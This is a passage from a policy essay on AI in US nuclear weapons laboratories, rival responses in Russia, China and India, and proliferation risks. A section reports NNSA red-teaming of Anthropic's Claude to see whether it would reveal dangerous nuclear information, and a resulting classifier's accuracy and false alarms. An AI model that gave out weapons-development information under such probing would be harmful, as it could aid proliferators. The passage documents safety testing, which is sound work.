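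In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, invited China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. Xi agreed to such a statement with Biden that November. Vaddi says the United States took a couple of years to obtain it, and he would not call it an agreement, only "the same sentence on two readouts of a meeting". His former colleague Chris McGuire says people often misremember it as a promise to keep AI out of command and control entirely. The American officials who sought the statement expected AI to be used widely in early warning, and wanted to reserve for humans only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

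Kimball urged Trump and Xi to open talks on AI in nuclear weapons systems at a summit planned for Washington in September 2026. By early November, diplomats from the United States, China and Russia were discussing the subject ahead of a three-way meeting in Shenzhen. The South China Morning Post first reported the discussions, and Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026) ("China, Russia and the US try to reach agreement on AI in the nuclear field") gives a full account of its report. One source told the newspaper that the three countries were concentrating on areas where they could agree, particularly the role of AI in nuclear command and control. Other sources used the very broad phrase "key weapon systems" to describe where working groups had discussed the use of AI.

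Diplomats from China, Russia and the US chose AI for their talks because it was one of the easier subjects, which is surprising if AI is supposed to be a source of nuclear tension. They had already dropped Ukraine and North Korea's weapons from the list, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026) ("SCMP learns of talks between China, Russia and the US on AI"). Putin's spokesman said that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China was against putting it on the agenda. China has long held that the countries with the largest arsenals should reduce them first, so AI isn't needed to explain its reluctance.

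None of the four points in the declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed on 19 November mentions AI or modernization. According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the leaders repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*, judged that Trump's trip had produced few tangible victories. The next day Ryabkov told reporters that the meeting might be a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks on nuclear arms, either with the United States alone or among the three, according to RIA Novosti (2026).

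Ryabkov had already said in June that Russia saw signals that Washington might want to discuss strategic stability, but that certain conditions had to be met first, including a change in American policy towards Russia, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). The conditions the newspaper described did not include the laboratories. That same week he said that Russia would keep its existing arrangements with the United States on missile launches and large strategic exercises, Vesti (2026) reported. A government that thought its rival had just escalated might have threatened those arrangements, which it could suspend with little loss.

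### What Russia and China are building

Changes in a rival's forces would be stronger evidence of how it views AI in the weapons laboratories than anything its diplomats say, because weapons are expensive. Russia and China are both changing their forces, but both programmes began before OpenAI's model reached Los Alamos in 2025, so the model cannot have caused either. Putin presented Russia's new delivery systems, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, in March 2018 and said they were a response to American missile defences. Researchers found China's new fields of missile silos in satellite photographs in 2021.

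Putin's explanation also suggests that if AI in the American laboratories worried Russia, its leaders would say so publicly. They like to cite an American programme to justify each new weapon, both to blame Washington and to reassure Russians. They have cited missile defence for more than twenty years but have not yet cited AI in warhead design.

Rivals may have good reason to worry more about other uses of AI than about its use in weapons laboratories. Vaddi gives the example of a mobile missile launcher in a forest. The United States might need two or three nuclear weapons to be sure of destroying it, because its information about the launcher's position would be slightly out of date. AI-guided conventional weapons already circling nearby could destroy it instead. Vaddi thinks this might eventually allow the United States to keep fewer nuclear weapons. But a Chinese officer who relies on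 mobile launchers to survive an attack would probably worry more about these conventional weapons than about a better warhead.

*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a study of American, Chinese and Russian rivalry by the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly divides the nuclear effects of AI into command and control, the structure of the nuclear balance, and conventional systems that get entangled with nuclear ones. Faster warhead design has no category of its own, though it could fall under the second.

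Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2024 that politics explains much of China's build-up. In his view, Chinese leaders see a larger arsenal as a way to make the United States accept China's rise, and have not worked out in detail how many warheads they need to survive an attack. If he is right, faster work at a laboratory in New Mexico might have little effect on Chinese plans by itself, though it could still matter as one more sign of American hostility.

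### Their own laboratories

Little is public about AI in Chinese and Russian warhead work, but both countries have invested in the computers and experiments that would make it useful.

The China Academy of Engineering Physics, in Mianyang, designs China's warheads. The United States put it on an export blacklist in 1997, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the academy had bought Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times since 2020. Scientists at one of its institutes have published research on finding new explosives with machine learning, which is close to what Mike Lang hopes to do at Los Alamos. Satellite images published in January 2025 showed a large laser fusion centre under construction in Mianyang. One analyst estimated that its experiment hall was about 50% bigger than the one at Livermore's National Ignition Facility.

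China has a strong reason to use AI in its weapons laboratories whatever the United States does. It has conducted only 45 nuclear tests, so its designers need to get more out of simulation. Rauf notes that in 2026 the United States accused China of secretly conducting very small tests, which China denied. American officials dated the suspected activity to years before Los Alamos began using AI, so if the accusation is true, China already wanted more data by then.

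Russia designs warheads in two closed cities, Sarov and Snezhinsk. Sarov has a powerful supercomputer and a new national centre for physics and mathematics whose research programme includes AI. Russia is also building a laser there with 192 beams, the same number as Livermore's.

Neither Russia nor China is known to have put a general-purpose AI model on its classified warhead computers, but there is no reason to expect an announcement. OpenAI had to sign an agreement with Los Alamos and wanted the publicity, whereas staff in Mianyang could download an open-weight model from a Chinese company such as DeepSeek without anyone outside hearing about it.

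If China turns out to have an AI programme for warheads, that will be weak evidence that the American one provoked it. Scientists and engineers everywhere are adopting AI because it helps them, and weapons scientists have the same motive. The partnerships may have affected how quickly China's leaders approved such work or how much they spent on it, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether they did.

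### India's refusal of the test ban

India once objected publicly and at length to what American laboratories might do with computers. In June 1996 its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that India could not sign the draft CTBT, partly because it would ban only explosions. She argued that the nuclear-weapon states could go on refining their weapons in the laboratory, while countries that had not tested much would have no way to catch up.

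India had tried to close this gap. Its negotiators proposed banning full nuclear tests and any release of nuclear energy that came from compressing fissile material with explosives. They also wanted the treaty tied to a timetable for disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states refused both. In August India blocked the conference from adopting the text. Australia then took it to the General Assembly, which approved it in September by 158 votes to 3. Ghose said India would not sign, "not now, nor later", and it still has not.

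India read the American programme correctly. In 1995 President Clinton made a strong stockpile stewardship programme a condition of his support for a nuclear test ban, and the Department of Energy was starting to buy much faster computers to replace what it would lose by not testing. The administration said so openly to win over the Senate, so Indian diplomats could work this out without secret information.

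But India had other reasons, and the objection was possibly not the main one. American satellites had spotted Indian preparations for a nuclear test in late 1995. Indian politicians resented the requirement that India ratify the treaty before it could enter into force, which they saw as an attempt to pressure India into joining. They were also thinking about China and Pakistan, neither of which had laboratories comparable to the American ones. In May 1998 India tested five devices, and its scientists said afterwards that the results would help them simulate new designs by computer, a capability India had objected to other states having.

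The case suggests that governments notice laboratory programmes and complain about them when asked to give something up. India objected to simulation because the treaty would have left it permanently behind. Nobody is asking Russia or China for a comparable sacrifice today, which may help explain why they have not mentioned AI. If Washington pressed China to ratify the CTBT or accept limits on its arsenal, Chinese diplomats could make nearly the same argument as Ghose, citing AI instead of 1990s supercomputers.

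India responded by staying out of a treaty, which neither side of the present debate emphasises. It did not try to match the American laboratories, and it was not discouraged by them. AI at Los Alamos may similarly lead a country to refuse to sign a future treaty long before any country changes its missile forces in response. But India was not a rival of the United States, and a country that fears an American attack may behave differently.

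### "Manhattan Project" as a signal

American officials have made a provocative comparison between their AI programmes and the Manhattan Project. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) collects examples. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The following February, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Tri-Valley CAREs points out that the executive order on Genesis used the comparison again and presented the programme as a race for technological dominance. A week later, the NNSA promised to use AI to "maintain America's strategic edge" in *NNSA Demonstrates Swift Action on Genesis Mission* (2025).

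Most people who say "Manhattan Project" about AI only mean that it is large, urgent and government-funded. When Wright or Williams says it, the metaphor is harder to separate from its origin, because their department inherited the laboratories that the original project built. Lenta.ru explained to its readers that the Manhattan Project was the American programme to develop nuclear weapons in the 1940s.

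Williams's comparison spread more widely abroad than the rest of the story. RT and Lenta.ru both included it in reports on Aires Tide that ran only a few paragraphs. Neither mentioned the five-month schedule, the achievement NNSA most wanted to advertise.

Intelligence analysts will discount this sort of language because it commits officials to nothing and is aimed mainly at Congress, which funds the programme. They will give more weight to budgets, factories and flight tests, but words can affect how they interpret that evidence. An analyst who sees NNSA buying a supercomputer has to decide whether it is for maintenance or for new weapons, and a speech about racing and dominance makes the second explanation more believable. It would also be hard to defend the officials by saying that rivals should ignore them, because Williams wants new weapons "in a timeframe that will influence adversary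 decision-making", which requires adversaries to be listening.

### Two predictions

Williams predicts that rivals will see less point in novel weapons once the United States can respond to them quickly. Critics predict that rivals will hedge, for example by keeping more warheads or preparing to test. Both predictions depend on Moscow and Beijing believing that AI has made American laboratories much faster. If their silence so far means that they have barely noticed, or that they doubt it because public audits show construction delays and shortfalls in plutonium pit production, neither effect will have begun.

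The low-yield submarine warhead is the closest thing to a past test of these predictions. The United States presented it as an answer to Russia's smaller nuclear weapons, and NNSA produced the first one only a year after the announcement, achieving the kind of responsiveness Williams wants without frontier models. Russia did not visibly lose interest in such weapons. It carried on with its new delivery systems, and in 2023 it began moving shorter-range nuclear weapons to Belarus. It issued a warning about the American warhead but did not obviously build anything because of it. One case involving a small weapon cannot settle the matter, but it should lower confidence in both predictions.

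Over the next few years, outsiders could watch for several things.

| What to watch | If Williams is right | If the critics are right | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New types of weapon | Russia and China start fewer projects, or drop some | They start as many or more | Missile defence; money |
| Warheads and launchers | No clear prediction | Larger reserves, more mobile launchers | The end of New START |
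| Test sites | Little new activity | New tunnels and instruments | American policy on testing |
| Official statements | Few complaints about the laboratories | Complaints that name AI or the laboratories | Propaganda |
| Arms control talks | Offers to trade away novel weapons | Demands for limits on the laboratories, or refusals to sign | Ukraine; Taiwan |

The main difficulty for critics is showing that Russia or China is responding to the laboratories' AI partnerships. Satellite images showed new construction at the Russian, Chinese and American test sites by 2023. If work at Novaya Zemlya or Lop Nur speeds up in 2027, Trump's order to resume testing will be a more obvious explanation than the use of a language model at a New Mexico weapons laboratory. A larger Chinese arsenal will also be weak evidence for the critics' case, since the Pentagon was forecasting one before the partnerships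 began.

Williams's prediction is even harder to check, because it predicts an absence of new weapons. If Russia announced no new types by 2030, the reason could be the one he gave or the cost of the war in Ukraine. Confirming his prediction would require more specific evidence, such as a Russian official's statement or a captured document showing that Russia cancelled a project because the Americans would have countered it too soon.

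Timing is a further obstacle, because a nuclear weapon usually takes ten years or more to develop. Nearly everything that Russia and China field before 2030 will therefore reflect choices they made before 2025. Changes in what they say, buy and demand should appear much earlier, so the dialogue promised at Shenzhen may be the most useful place to look, if it ever begins. A Russian or Chinese request to discuss how Los Alamos uses AI would be the first direct evidence that either government sees this use as a threat, though American officials could also ask them.

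## What it does to the spread of nuclear weapons

Critics fear that countries without nuclear weapons will see less point in restraint while the United States uses AI to improve its own. They also fear that combining AI with weapons expertise will make it easier for others to build a bomb. Officials reply that NNSA and the weapons laboratories also use AI to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

### Two kinds of proliferation

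Diplomats call the growth or improvement of existing arsenals "vertical" proliferation, and the acquisition of weapons by new countries "horizontal" proliferation. Either can happen without the other. A better American warhead would not add to the nine nuclear-armed states, and a tenth state could build a crude bomb while every existing arsenal shrank. The American government wants better weapons of its own and no new nuclear states, and these goals are logically consistent.

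The NPT connects arms control to nonproliferation, because most countries gave up nuclear weapons partly in return for the disarmament promise in Article VI, though exactly what it requires is unclear. They also had a reason largely unrelated to American warheads, which is that a country is safer if its neighbours have no bomb. Germany and Poland, for example, would both have grounds to stay in the treaty even if no nuclear-armed state ever disarmed.

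### Whether other countries follow the example

Ray Acheson argues that deterrence encourages the spread of nuclear weapons. This argument matters most inside a government that is considering building a bomb, because its leaders have to win over officials, scientists and voters. When the United States uses its most advanced technology to improve its nuclear weapons, supporters of a bomb can cite its example, and opponents can no longer say that the world is moving away from nuclear weapons.

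The historical record doesn't support a simple version of this argument. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, when the world's stockpile had roughly halved from its 1986 peak of about 70,000 warheads. North Korea first tested in 2006, after further cuts. South Africa dismantled its bombs around the end of the Cold War, but mainly because its regional conflicts were ending and its government was about to change. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, call geopolitical tensions and security concerns "the most potent driver" of the pursuit of nuclear weapons.

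Scholars disagree about how much disarmament matters beyond that. Christopher Ford, who defended the narrow reading of Article VI, has argued that the United States gained little extra help against proliferators from its large nuclear cuts after the Cold War. In a 2012 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf judged a link between disarmament and nonproliferation plausible but modest.

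The link may be stronger for countries that have no interest in a bomb but whose help the inspectors need. After the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, drew up an "Additional Protocol" that gives it wider access in countries that agree. Brazil has not agreed, and in its 2008 defence strategy it said it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Brazil also wants to protect its enrichment technology and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine, so disarmament may be partly an excuse. Still, a government that cites the unkept bargain can weaken inspections without wanting a weapon itself.

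American officials can argue that modernization has the opposite effect on allies. Japan and South Korea could build nuclear weapons but rely on American ones, and might reconsider if they doubted that the American weapons worked. Polls in South Korea show strong public support for a national bomb, but in 2023 the country reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT, and the United States agreed to consult it more closely about nuclear planning. This suggests that reassurance can prevent proliferation. But the United States offered consultation and submarine visits, not a new warhead, and South Koreans have worried more about whether an American president would defend them than about the quality of the weapons.

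AI probably accounts for only a small part of any effect on these countries, whose diplomats object to modernization in general. AI would matter more if it led to a visible series of new warheads.

### How expertise could leak

Weapons knowledge has long spread through people and papers. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company where he worked, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 1999 investigators found that a Los Alamos scientist had copied weapons codes onto portable tapes. They never recovered some of the tapes, though the government never proved that anyone else had received them.

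The Genesis Mission could make a breach of weapons records more damaging. The Department of Energy plans to keep its digitised weapons records in one central archive and link them to the results of nuclear tests. The department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* also describes a platform that will bring together data, models and AI agents from the department and NNSA. A thief could then search for the right document instead of having to know where it was filed. Bahrad Sokhansanj, a former Livermore scientist who studies law and AI, told Scientific American that the department should spend some of the Genesis money on cybersecurity, to keep hackers from spreading its discoveries.

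A digital archive can also improve security by recording who opened each file and limiting each person to what the job requires, which is difficult with boxes of paper. The department plans access controls throughout, but outsiders have no way to check how well they will work.

A stolen archive of test data would probably help China more than a country with no nuclear weapons. If AI mainly benefits states with test data, as Austin Long argues, then test data is what other laboratories lack. But a newcomer needs a working bomb rather than an optimised one, and most nuclear-armed states succeeded at their first test without anyone else's records. A newcomer's main difficulty is obtaining plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The diffusion objection is therefore partly about vertical proliferation, the growth or improvement of existing arsenals.

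Staff also move between the laboratories and AI companies, taking a general sense of which methods work. American law forbids them to reveal weapons secrets even after they leave, but it is harder to apply to general experience of connecting AI models to engineering software, which is useful for designing engines as well as warheads. No public case shows that the recent partnerships have helped another country in this way.

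### Hiding a programme and finding one

Allison and Herzog give the most systematic account of how AI could help new states acquire nuclear weapons. They distinguish technologies that make a secret programme easier to build or hide, such as AI models and 3D printers, from technologies that make one easier to find, such as satellites and sensors. Companies improve AI models continuously because customers pay for them, while governments tend to improve detection in bursts after a crisis. For example, inspectors gained wider powers after Iraq's secret programme was discovered, and tools for tracking illicit trade improved after Khan's network was exposed.

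Allison and Herzog use an arbitrary scale to compare the ability to build and hide a programme, *P(t)*, with the ability to detect one, *D(t)*. The proliferators' relative advantage at time *t* is *P(t)* − *D(t)*. Allison and Herzog start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so detectors are well ahead in 2025. *P* then rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. It has a ceiling because software cannot remove the physical work of producing nuclear material. *D* rises in steps.

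In Allison and Herzog's model, the chance of detecting a secret programme falls as the proliferators' advantage grows, but never below 10%. They assume that states begin such programmes at an average rate of one every 20 years. They multiply this rate by the chance that a programme escapes detection, and add up the results over ten years to get *R*, the expected number of undetected attempts. The probability of at least one undetected attempt in that period is 1 − e^(−*R*).

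They test three speeds of progress in the enabling technologies. They also ask what would happen if governments invested heavily in detection early, and if a large lead for proliferators tempted more states to try. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| Time for enabling technologies to double | Usual detection upgrades | Early investment in detection | Usual upgrades, more states tempted | Early investment, more states tempted |
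|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

In the slowest case, early investment keeps detectors ahead for the whole decade; without it, proliferators overtake them after a little over six years. In the fastest case, investment achieves much less, and Allison and Herzog put more weight on controlling AI models and on reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

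Allison and Herzog present the model as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast. They acknowledge that it leaves out alliances and rivalries, and that real governments do not decide independently of one another. The percentages deserve a good deal of caution. With one attempt every 20 years, even detectors that caught only 10% of programmes would leave a 36% chance of an undetected attempt in a decade, so the 33% in the fastest case is already close to the maximum. They chose the 20-year rate partly by counting programmes that came to light after 1991, which omits any that stayed hidden.

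The model's output also changes sharply when the two sides are nearly even. Moving from a five-point lead for detectors to a five-point lead for proliferators cuts the chance of detection from 89% to 21%, so the result depends heavily on when two invented lines cross. One of the paper's policy claims, that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest cases, also looks wrong. By the paper's own equations, the risk falls by only about 6%.

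The broader argument doesn't depend on these numbers, but some scholars doubt it because states have often struggled to absorb complicated technology into their nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog reply that most states will already have people who are used to commercial AI, and point out that Ukraine built its military drone operations around hobbyist drone racers. The example shows how fast a skill can spread, but flying a racing drone is much closer to flying a military one than using a chatbot is to running an enrichment plant.

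Allison and Herzog locate the danger in commercial models, and this is their most important point for the dispute about the laboratories. They write that these tools are increasingly "no longer property of national weapons labs". If OpenAI withdrew o3 from Los Alamos, a government with a secret nuclear weapons programme could still use whatever models were on the market.

### Detecting dangerous questions

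The best-documented benefit of cooperation between NNSA and an AI company is a safeguard for a commercial model. In April 2024, NNSA staff began red teaming Anthropic's Claude in a secure environment, deliberately trying to make it reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that President Biden issued a memorandum in October calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to run classified safety tests of AI. The detailed results for Claude are not public.

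After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. NNSA had written the list at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

Anthropic didn't want to give users' conversations to the government, and NNSA couldn't share its secrets with Anthropic, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and NNSA checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

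Those figures imply that almost three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous, which left only about 80 harmless ones. Zero false alarms in 80 prompts is consistent with an underlying false alarm rate of 1%, or even 3%. Such a rate would matter in ordinary use, where dangerous conversations are very rare. If users had 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects and ten dangerous ones, a 1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms and only nine or ten correct detections.

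The classifier did produce false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a share of Claude's traffic. During a period of heavy news from the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing events there. These conversations were identified as harmless after another tool summarised groups of flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This was a fair test of whether it worked outside the original prompts, but the testers may not behave like a foreign weapons scientist. Anthropic has also not published detection or false alarm rates for real conversations.

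Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called the company's promise "security theater". She argued that a model's abilities are limited by its training data, so if Claude was never trained on nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

Khlaaf may be right that the present danger is small, but people can also produce sensitive information by combining public sources. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976, and how the government classified his work. Nobody built the device to test whether the design would work, but the case shows that officials may consider a document dangerous even if its writer never saw a secret. The same could be true of a chatbot's answer.

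The cooperation may not have survived Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in March 2026 that the Energy Department was reviewing its uses of Anthropic's technology, and made no exception for this work. By July the company was advertising for an analyst of "Radiological & Nuclear Harms", at a salary in the mid to upper $200,000s. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* that for such jobs the company wanted practical expertise in the subject and people who could think like an attacker. Anthropic can hire people with some of the knowledge it needs, but they cannot use classified information without the government's permission.

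Defenders of the weapons work can claim only limited credit for this safeguard, because it reduces a danger that comes from commercial chatbots. The public would need that protection whether or not Los Alamos used AI to design warheads.

### Finding secret programmes and checking treaties

One of the Genesis challenges is to use AI models to find signs of secret weapons work. The models would combine satellite images, environmental measurements, intelligence and public data, then give an analyst the evidence with a confidence score. The Department of Energy expects the job to get harder as more countries build nuclear power plants, because analysts will have more legitimate activity to sort through. Its published plan sets no target for accuracy. False alarms would be much the same problem as with the chatbot classifier, except that an error could contribute to an international crisis.

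Herbert Lin warned Scientific American that many people treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth". If the United States relied on an AI model to accuse a country of building a bomb, it would also have to convince other governments, many of which remember the false claims made in 2003 about Iraq's weapons. They would want to see the underlying photographs and measurements.

International bodies already use AI for similar purposes. According to Allison and Herzog, the organisation that monitors the test ban applies machine learning to seismic waves, sound waves and traces of radioactive material to help distinguish nuclear explosions from earthquakes. The IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections, where it can pick out unusual events in images and video. Such tools can go unused for years because governments worry about sovereignty and commercial secrets, and the agencies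 must first show that the tools are reliable.

AI is less likely to replace physical measurement when countries check each other's weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Experts from both countries could check such a measurement themselves, but they have no comparable way to check an AI system's judgement. AI could still help inspectors decide where to look.

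### Whether warhead designers need the models

Officials can argue that these benefits depend on the weapons laboratories, because only people who know how nuclear weapons work can judge what is dangerous. A company's staff may not recognise classified information they have never been allowed to see. Someone with the right clearance has to compare a model's answers with classified facts, on a computer approved to hold both. Nobody could do this properly if the laboratories had no access to frontier models.

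Scientists can judge whether a model's answers are dangerous without using the model to design warheads. NNSA had already been testing Claude for nine months when OpenAI and Los Alamos announced their agreement. Wendin Smith, the official who told Axios in 2024 that there was a "national security imperative" to test AI for nuclear risks, led NNSA's office for counterterrorism and counterproliferation rather than its warhead programmes. Her office needs the knowledge of weapons scientists at the laboratories, but that doesn't mean those scientists need a model for their other work.

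The two purposes overlapped from early on. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that NNSA and Anthropic had also been looking for safe ways to deploy Claude in top secret settings. Defenders and critics of this overlap could both be right. A defender would say that a laboratory that wants to use a model has a good reason to test it thoroughly, and that a company with a useful product gets more of the experts' time. A critic would say that safety testing gave the company a respectable way into a weapons laboratory.

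Some protective work needs much less weapons knowledge than officials suggest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Lackner and Kara (2025) argue that companies can do a lot to keep AI from helping terrorists without discussing how a bomb works. Terrorists' main obstacle is getting nuclear material, so the most urgent task is to keep models from helping anyone steal it or sabotage a nuclear plant. They base this on 2025 meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts that the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum funded. They suggest that the AI community may have neglected nuclear risks partly because people assumed that progress required classified information. Their argument applies less well to governments, which can produce their own material.

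The Department of Energy's explanations for the Genesis challenges also suggest that some of the work is separable. The department justifies NNSA's role in spotting secret programmes by the agency's knowledge of the nuclear fuel cycle (the production and processing of nuclear material), but it justifies the agency's role in tracing an exploded device to its maker by its history of designing weapons. The table applies this distinction to the other benefits.

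| Task | Main knowledge needed | Could people outside the warhead programmes do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting nuclear tests | Seismology, radioactive traces | Yes, an international body already does |
| Finding secret nuclear plants | Fuel cycle, satellite images, trade | Mostly |
| Testing chatbots | Weapons knowledge for the hardest questions | A small cleared team could |
| Tracing an exploded device | Past weapon designs | Only with designers' help |
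| Confirming that a warhead is genuine before dismantlement | Warhead design | Only with designers' help |

A government could therefore get most of these benefits without AI-assisted warhead design. It could give models only to nonproliferation staff and a few cleared testers, and consult designers when necessary. A company could write the same limits into its licence, although it would again have to trust NNSA to follow them.

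Officials could still object that people can't maintain their expertise in nuclear weapons by checking a chatbot's answers. The people who can recognise a dangerous idea learned to do so through years of weapons work, and their successors will need practice too. Congress accepted a version of this argument in 2015, well before the laboratories had frontier models, when it created a programme to exercise the full range of skills needed to design and build warheads.

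Critics can reply that inspecting old warheads, studying past tests and dismantling retired weapons would preserve much of this knowledge. Every American designer who started after 1992 has learned without taking part in a nuclear test. But designers may lose the ability to assess an unfamiliar design if they never work on one. To prevent that, they could practise, with or without AI, on designs that the government has no plans to build, though Russia and China would have to take the government's word that it had no such plans.
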